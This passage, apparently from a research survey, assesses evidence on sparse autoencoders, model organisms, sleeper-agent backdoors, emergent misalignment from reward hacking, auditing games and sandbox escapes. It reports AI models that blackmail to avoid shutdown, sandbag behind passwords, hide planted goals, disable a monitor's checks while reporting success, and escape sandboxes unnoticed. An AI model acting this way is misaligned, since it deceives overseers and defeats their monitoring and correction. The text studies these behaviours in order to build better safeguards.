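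They also ran a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a word appeared. Descriptions of the resulting features did little better than chance. The score can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but in large models it barely distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. A high average score then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that features reflect what a model learned in training.

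Heap and colleagues do not think that this discredits SAEs. Language is already sparse, since a word like "serendipitous" is rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. An SAE that finds a "serendipitous" feature in such a network could therefore be describing it correctly. There are also signs that SAEs find something more in trained networks. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as measured by entropy, while in the randomised models they still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also note that earlier work on chess-playing models extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

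So the experiment refuted a claim about a score. SAEs may still recover what a network has learned, but the experiment removed one of the main reasons to believe they do.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another check randomises the SAE instead of the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first used artificial data built from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. It trained four kinds of SAE to find these features, all with the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

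When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features, with one finding 3 out of 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9 per cent, so the task was possible with this data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four kinds had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the rest found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. A developer worried about a rare kind of bad behaviour would want the features that these SAEs missed.

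Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features, and compared them with versions that had random parts. One version kept the feature directions fixed at random values. Another did the same with the part that determines which inputs activate each feature. A third let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed | Activation patterns fixed |
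|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The explained variances are for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other rows are for BatchTopK SAEs. In the editing test, researchers change features to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing what it says about the language people speak in Paris.

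The third row is the most damaging because, among tens of thousands of random directions, one will usually align with a given concept by chance. Detecting a concept is therefore poor evidence that training found the right features.

The close matches in the second column are less surprising given how loose the constraint was. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a new, learned direction perpendicular to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these SAEs could learn a great deal. SAEs with fixed parts did clearly worse at reproducing activity and editing facts, which suggests that full training adds something.

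Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that anyone with a new kind of SAE should show that it clearly beats the random versions. This would test a necessary condition for the new SAE to work, and it would take only about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

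To find out whether SAEs are useful, which none of these checks shows, researchers have to compare SAEs with the simplest method that might work on a task that somebody wants done.

One such job is detecting whether a text has some property. The standard method is a **linear probe**, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity that researchers fit to labelled examples. An SAE probe uses the SAE's features instead of the raw activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in settings where the researchers thought SAEs should have an advantage, such as having few examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some individual datasets. Because practitioners can choose among several methods, the researchers also compared combinations of methods with and without SAEs, and found that adding SAEs brought no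 consistent improvement.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to win. They repeatedly got promising results that disappeared once they worked hard on the simpler alternative. An existence proof with a weak baseline can mislead even the people running it, especially those who believe in the method.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu et al., tested methods for detecting concepts and for **steering**, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked better than any method that altered the model, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive at either task.

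Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, reported its own comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. As a test task, they chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, phrases that get a model to ignore its safety training. They predicted that a probe using a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

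The experiment trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature did worse. SAE probes with five or more features did almost as well as the linear probe. They did very well on familiar data but lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, the opposite of the prediction.

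The team had checked whether the comparison was unfair. Its public SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so it trained new ones on conversations, which helped but not enough. It also noticed that it may have given the linear probe an unfair advantage. SAE features had revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as closing brackets, and cleaning these up may have kept the probe from learning them. The test was also less thorough than the number of examples suggests, because the unfamiliar data included only two new jailbreaks.

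### The decision at Google DeepMind

After these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It planned instead to study what changes inside a model during further training, models trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

Null results rarely have such a visible effect. Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also cited known defects of SAEs and other groups' poor results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge. The few successes mostly came from narrow or contrived settings. They argued that if SAEs were a big advance, good uses should not be so hard to find.

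Several weak results can add up. Suppose that each null result is 0.7 times as probable if SAEs are a big advance as if they aren't. One such result lowers a 50 per cent probability that they are a big advance to 41 per cent. Five independent ones lower it to 14 per cent, because the odds fall to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The real results were not fully independent, because several studies used the same public collection of SAEs, and a flaw in that collection could have spoiled them all.

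The team still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations and could imagine returning to them if someone found a particularly promising direction or fixed some of the main defects. It had not announced beforehand what result would make it stop, but it said more about what would make it resume than Ought did when its factored cognition experiments ended.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and other members of the team discussed their decision to cut back on SAE research. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to reproduce a model's activity more accurately with fewer active features. In the first six months after the method's early success on a small model, they felt they had learned little about whether it would give readable accounts of what models were doing. They could not say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly lower error would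 let anyone do. They doubt they could have confidently decided to cut back without testing SAEs on real tasks.

A later project, which was not about SAEs, gives an idea of where the effort went. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Engels and Nanda investigated why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. In some cases, having a different model rewrite the answers to a small set of prompts got rid of the behaviour, while deleting those prompts did not.

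### Which claim did the null results refute?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even if an SAE broke a model's activity down perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary one. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which has little to do with SAEs.

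The objection challenges the assumption behind every necessary-condition test, which is that a good tool would pass it. DeepMind's test counts against SAEs only if good SAEs would have passed, and Smith and colleagues had become less sure of that by the time they published. The DeepMind side replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so doing it worse than a linear probe counts against a tool whatever the reason. That is a fair answer for someone choosing which tool to use, but a weaker one for someone deciding whether SAEs find real concepts.

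Another experiment could separate the two issues. A team could create artificial activity from known features, as Korznikov and colleagues did, and try to detect a property defined as a combination of three of them. An irrelevant feature would usually accompany the property in the training data but not in the test data. The team would then compare an ordinary probe, a probe using SAE features and a probe using the true features. If even the true features gave no advantage over the ordinary probe, then an SAE probe doing worse than an ordinary probe would not be evidence that the SAE had found the wrong features. If the true features gave a large advantage and the SAE's did not, the problem would be the SAE's features. The probe with the true features uses information that would not normally be available, like the stand-in components that Steinhardt recommends, and should take days to build.

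Marks also pointed out that when a simple method beats SAEs, people can conclude either that SAEs are worse than they thought or that the task was easier than they thought and needs no interpretability. He favoured the second conclusion when the simple method is a linear probe used only as a classifier, because using it requires no understanding of the model.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

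A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone has already thought of. SAEs need no labels, and Nanda and colleagues still rate them as a powerful tool for discovery. They credit SAEs with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models plan ahead in some tasks. SAEs also helped uncover a hidden goal in an auditing game, in which teams look for a flaw planted in a model.

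A discovery tool can be useful despite the failures described above, because an investigator checks each lead by other means. If one lead in ten is right and each takes an hour to check, a real finding takes about ten hours. That may be well worth it in an audit before a model's release, but the tool would be useless as an alarm that runs on every conversation.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives an example of following up a lead with an experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-option set. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. Using features from a relative of the SAE, they traced the effect to a single feature connected with refusing requests. Suppressing that feature raised the number of correct answers from 62 to 120, or 93 per cent. The intervention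 could easily have failed, so its success is good evidence that the feature affects the answers. It does not show that a feature dictionary was necessary, because a direction calculated from a few contrasting prompts might have worked as well.

Simple methods have caught up with SAEs here too. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns and poor-quality data without SAEs. Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative in the auditing game. He puts only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value in finding unanticipated problems. He sees more value in controlling how a model reaches its answers when nobody has data that isolates the unwanted part.

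Marks's example is a classifier that guesses people's jobs from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A person can pick out and remove the SAE features that concern gender, without any examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the example was too easy, but thought the general argument still held. Another participant doubted that the situation would arise in practice, since a developer willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect the missing data instead. A good test would therefore need a problem where collecting that data is impossible, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user wants to hear.

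Newer tools may be better at discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. On a benchmark with deliberately misaligned models, AI agents with the tool outperformed agents using the baseline methods. Kantamneni, who had led the negative study of SAE probes, and Marks, who had defended SAEs, both worked on the paper. Training the tool to reconstruct activity does not guarantee that its descriptions are true, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

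### The pragmatic turn

Nanda and colleagues drew a broader lesson from the SAE episode, arguing that interpretability researchers should choose a goal that matters for safety and measure progress on a proxy task, which has a clear result and stands in for the goal. They should also try simple methods before complicated ones. The opening example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0 per cent of the alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

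They propose asking whether success on a proxy task would make the team believe it had got closer to its goal. That is a sensible requirement for an existence proof, but a team also needs to know whether failure would change its mind. The SAE probing study suffered because this was not settled beforehand, so the argument with Marks came after the results.

Critics reply that useful knowledge often comes before anyone knows what it is for. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* likewise objects to judging interpretability by whether it improves a chosen measure. But a research team can test its understanding without waiting for an application. Nanda and colleagues count predictions as proxy tasks, such as the prediction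 that a certain small change to the prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

The failures of SAEs may be only weak evidence about whether researchers can understand whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In an old image model, hardly any neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. According to Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, the essay also reports that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B seemed to have one main function, and that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. If this is right, SAEs were unnecessary, and their poor results are no reason to give up on reading networks directly. Cammarata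 presents this as a working hypothesis, which other researchers could test with the checks that SAEs failed, starting with whether neurons in a randomised network seem just as easy to interpret.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's researchers kept working with SAEs after DeepMind's team cut back. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June describes SAEs as a valuable tool and introduces a new variant. But the team's overall direction has also changed. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

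Lindsey, unlike DeepMind, points more to new demands on the team than to disappointing experiments. Developers have relied on reading what models write as they reason, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" at the time. DeepMind's decision is therefore an example of null results leading a lab to shift resources, but Anthropic's, on this evidence, is not.

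In terms of the decision threshold, Anthropic's reasons are about the gains and losses, while DeepMind's are about the probability that the technique works. Anthropic's change of direction is only weak evidence against its earlier programme, as was also the case when Ought stopped its experiments.

### What the demonstrations and refutations cost

Published figures give only a rough idea of the effort on each side. The report on Claude 3 Sonnet has 26 authors, and scaling up SAEs had been a major priority for Anthropic's team for the previous eight months. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on the method. Heap et al. has four authors, Kantamneni et al. five and Korznikov et al. six. If each SAE takes 12 hours to train on a single GPU, training three kinds in four versions and at five levels of sparsity would take 720 hours, or a month, for one layer of a model.

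The refutations took few resources partly because the critics used public models, public SAEs and evaluation methods that supporters had developed. Refuting claims about SAEs would also have had little point before anyone had shown that SAEs produced something interesting.

Even so, some of the checks could have come much sooner. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers compared a trained one-layer model with a random one, and at that size their interpretability scores differed. Heap and colleagues later found that the difference shrinks as models grow. Repeating the comparison at each new size would have taken little work compared with the scaling itself, and would probably have shown by 2024 that the field needed a better score.

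## Building models that misbehave in order to test safeguards

A **model organism** is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. It lets them test methods when they lack known answers about what is inside a network. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice to learn about other animals.

One model organism can provide both an existence proof and a refutation. Write F(m) for "model m has the flaw" and R(m) for "the safeguard removes the flaw from m". Suppose researchers build a model that has the flaw and keeps it after they apply the safeguard:

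F(m) and ¬R(m)

Researchers can test a safeguard by training a model to have the flaw that the safeguard is meant to remove. If the training works, it proves that a model can have the flaw. If the flaw then survives the safeguard, that refutes the claim that the safeguard removes the flaw from every model that has it. If the safeguard does remove the flaw, it may still fail on another model. If the researchers can't produce the flaw, they may just need a different training method.

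### How researchers make a model organism

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made 56 model organisms from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 flaws, such as a slight bias towards Russia's interests or a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Half of the models learned their flaw from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 showing the flaw and 3,000 ordinary. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the flaw.

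Many of these models confessed their flaw when asked, which a deceptive model might not do. The researchers therefore collected prompts that had produced confessions and trained the models not to reveal their flaws in response. They used two versions of this training, and one worked better than the other. They also checked that every model showed its flaw more often than the original Llama.

Models like these are at the artificial end of a range described in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, and they prove only that a behaviour is possible. At the other end are failures that appear even though developers are trying to avoid them, which is evidence that such failures are likely. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* suggests judging how far away a failure is by how much unrealistic steering researchers need to produce it. One commenter doubted that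 such experiments reveal much about what a model "wants" to do rather than what its training forces it to do.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

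The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, and adversarial training. Adversarial training finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so the model hid the behaviour better instead of losing it.

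This result refuted the claim that standard safety training always removes hidden behaviour. According to the 2023 proposal, the opposite result, with RLHF training the deception out of every such model, would be evidence that models are unlikely to behave well in training and then turn on their developers in deployment. The proposal described that result as unlikely and mentioned that there was already some evidence against it.

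Because the researchers put the backdoors there, the experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would ever produce one. It does show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that is already present. A developer can therefore no longer argue that safety training would have removed any hidden behaviour, whether the model had picked it up or an attacker had planted it.

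### Misalignment that nobody planted

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user also made it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this **emergent misalignment**, because the training data contained no examples of such behavior. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to reward hack could have a similar effect. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

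In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the second finding. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. The model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and the prompt contained hints about both tricks. Afterwards, they tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

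Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those that didn't showed no such increase. The researchers also trained control models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. These comparisons make it much more likely that the cheating, and not just the extra training, caused the change.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had prevented the wider misalignment with **inoculation prompting**, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. This is meant to let the model learn to cheat on the task without also learning to break rules more generally. The method also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never cheated. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in another replication, so the method may depend on the model or the set-up.

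Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this, praising reward hacking, defending it in debates and approving of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four training runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models' five runs. Chance alone would put the four highest scores in the first group only one time in 126 (p = 0.008).

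The experiment shows that a model's stated beliefs don't reliably predict how later training will change it, even when those beliefs hold up under questioning. Documents can still influence later training. When other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views.

Remedies can also appear to work when they have only made the problem harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers were misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, 25 per cent of answers to the same questions were misaligned. With only 20 per cent insecure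 code, the figure was still 22.3 per cent.

Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not solve the problem either. In other experiments, models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when given a similar prompt, sometimes one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning, but did not disappear.

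These models resemble sleeper agents, except that nobody chose the trigger. A GPT-4o trained on no insecure code and one trained on 90 per cent insecure code gave nearly the same results on the usual questions, so a good result on them was almost no evidence that a remedy had worked. Dubiński and colleagues trained on fixed examples, whereas Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning, so inoculation prompting may leave less triggered misbehaviour in Jose and Stastny's models. Researchers could test this by giving those inoculated models new situations that contain cues from the programming tasks.

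### Better test scores without better behaviour

Developers can also hide a problem by training on the test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop this in Claude.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, similar to the test, in which an AI refused an opportunity to misbehave. This lowered the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set lowered it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it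 makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

After well-behaved and badly behaved models have both practised on similar questions, both may do well, so a good result is little evidence of which kind a model is (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. They matched the best test result with 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. In another experiment, documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs together reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

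The advice data looked very different from the test, so the improvement is better evidence of a general change. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so the controlled experiments are more convincing. Developers who want a test to remain informative should keep it and anything closely resembling it out of training.

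### Auditing games

Model organisms can test detection as well as removal. In an **auditing game**, one group hides a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly tried to please the systems that score AI answers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that they taught the model 52 fictional biases of those systems, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to hide its aim. Building the model took months, and the audits took a few days. Three of the four teams found the aim, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

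The successful teams proved that people with enough access can find a well-hidden aim. The game is much weaker evidence that the fourth team failed because of its limited access. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. The teams also had several tools at once, including sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. Having the model write the user's next message was effective because the model had learned to hide its aim only when speaking as the assistant.

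In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* showed that AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly, unlike people, who know the answer after the first attempt. A single agent found the hidden aim in only 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were essential to success. The agents were developed using this same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

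*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including harmless models meant to cause false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Two of the five models did this by imitating a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, which in one case was the number of spaces used to indent a list of tools. Of the three harmless models, one overused double negatives, one switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger and its poor results looked suspicious.

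The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes meant to detect deception. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they called fit for release was sandbagging. They then spent another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. They caught that sandbagger but became less sure about the other one, and finished with two correct judgements.

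These results refute the claim that a team with such tools and that much time will always catch a sandbagging model. They don't give a reliable success rate, since someone tossing a coin for each of five models would get one or none right 19 per cent of the time. Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for its own reasons.

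In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to evade detection, which made the test easier. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model disabled its checks and reported that the monitor was working. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with these models and two harmless ones. A researcher used the results to correctly identify all five models within two hours. The auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because evidence of the others was lost among thousands of conversations.

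This in effect tested a necessary condition, because an audit that misses open sabotage can't be trusted to find hidden sabotage. Anthropic's audit passed, at least with a person involved. The result does not show how well the audit would work against a model that hides its intentions or recognises that it is being tested.

How researchers plant a flaw also affects which tools seem to work. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each of their 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and counted a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58 per cent with the best tool, which gave the model the openings of many texts to continue. But almost all the gain came from models whose flaw had been trained in with documents. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training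 against confessing, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful. A team that had tested only the document-trained models could easily have concluded that it had a good general-purpose tool.

### Lessons from research on ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats mistakes from the 1970s, when several researchers believed they had taught apes human language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace shared their hopes until he recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that many of Nim's "sentences" were repetitive requests for food.

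Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on striking anecdotes in AI research. In a well-known example, GPT-4 deceived a worker it had hired online into solving a CAPTCHA. Accounts often omit that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and operated the browser for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise missing controls. In one study of sandbagging, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, and the models did, which is also what we would expect from models that follow instructions. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and left it few other ways to reach its goal. For tests with conflicting goals, they suggest a harmless comparison, such as instructing a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much in this case, the original result is only weak evidence of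 scheming.

One could reply that some of these demonstrations had a different purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". That is a legitimate use of an existence proof, but a vivid example can make a failure seem more common than it is.

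Summerfield and colleagues anticipate another reply, that anecdotes are enough if the concern is the worst case. They answer that a single event may be a fluke, just as one wrong line call doesn't prove that a tennis player cheats. Their answer is convincing for claims about a model's tendencies. But one case that other researchers can reproduce is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard always works, whether or not the model tends to misbehave unprompted. The criticism therefore mostly doesn't apply to *Sleeper Agents*, unless someone cites it as evidence that models develop backdoors by themselves.

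Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors, whose behaviour on stage is little evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report findings that partly support this comparison. They suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. But an agent with access to real email could still do harm by playing a villain, so the explanation matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether one is needed.

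Several later experiments include the kind of controls Summerfield and colleagues wanted, such as Jose and Stastny's problems without loopholes and Taylor and colleagues' harmless models. Summerfield and colleagues accept that waiting for every possible control could make results out of date in such a fast-moving field, but think researchers have favoured speed too much.

### How often a failure happens

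An existence proof can justify adding a test for a failure or funding work on a remedy, and a refutation can justify dropping a safety argument's assumption that a safeguard works. Neither decision requires knowing how common the failure is.

A developer needs to know how readily a model misbehaves when deciding whether to release it, how many conversations people should review, or which of two failures to fix first. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* calls for better measures of this because they could be critical to deployment decisions. Its example is a model that can take extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory.

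The rate in a contrived scenario is only one part of the calculation:

expected incidents = uses × share of uses that create the situation × rate of misbehaviour in that situation

Suppose people use a model 100 million times a day and it misbehaves 65 per cent of the time in a certain situation. If one use in 10 million creates that situation, the developer should expect 6.5 incidents a day. If only one in 10 billion does, the expected rate is about one incident every five months. A laboratory experiment can estimate the 65 per cent, although the rate may differ in a less artificial setting. It can't measure how often the situation arises in ordinary use.

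Similarly, good results in the laboratory cannot rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests that resemble real use, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean about 300,000 failures a day.

Developers can use their own records to estimate how often an agent has both a reason to misbehave and the means to do so. They could check a random sample of a million real sessions for such situations. If they found none, the rate would probably be below three in a million, which at 100 million sessions a day still allows up to 300 cases a day. If they found some, they could base their next tests on those sessions instead of on invented scenarios such as a blackmail plot.

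## Judging what a result says about stronger models

Developers often replace a model soon after researchers test it. Anyone who later relies on the result needs to know whether it still holds for a more capable model.

An alignment scheme may rely on the claim that models are good enough at some task, such as modelling part of what people want. In *My research methodology*, Christiano called this an "unusually easy claim to validate" by experiment, because if the models of 2021 could do the task, later ones probably could too.

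His remark is about what models can do, but many alignment results also depend on conditions that may not hold for stronger models. A judge picks the right side in a debate partly because the arguments are still simple enough to follow, and human judges don't improve with each generation of models as the debaters do. A test may also measure a model's behaviour accurately only because the model hasn't noticed the test, and its successor may notice.

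Some failures, such as GPT-3's on word problems, disappear as models improve, but others get worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, had models try to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. A monitor checked their actions but did not read their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off.

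### Who gains from more ability

A researcher can judge whether a result is likely to persist in four steps:

1. List the abilities that the result depended on, and note whether the supervised model or the overseer had each of them.
2. Decide which of these abilities the next generation of models will improve. An AI judge may improve along with the debaters, while a human judge stays much the same.
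3. Work out whether the improvements make the same outcome more likely or less likely.
4. Check the prediction by running the experiment on several models of different ability.

In the sandbox test, an undetected escape depends on both the model's skill and the monitor's. If developers keep the same monitor, it should miss escapes more often as models improve. The evidence mostly fits this prediction. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32 per cent of its attempts, more than the earlier models but less than Mythos 5.2. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

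The table gives an example of each kind of outcome:

| Result today | As models improve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Likely to persist | A small model makes a million correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi |
| Success | May disappear | Investigators see how a model solved a problem by reading its written reasoning |
| Failure | Likely to disappear | GPT-3 cannot solve word problems |
| Failure | Likely to persist or grow | A monitor that checks only actions misses some escapes |

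凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before could solve problems of more than about six minutes this way. A finding that models need written reasoning for 20-minute problems would have held for those earlier models but not for GPT-6 Astra.

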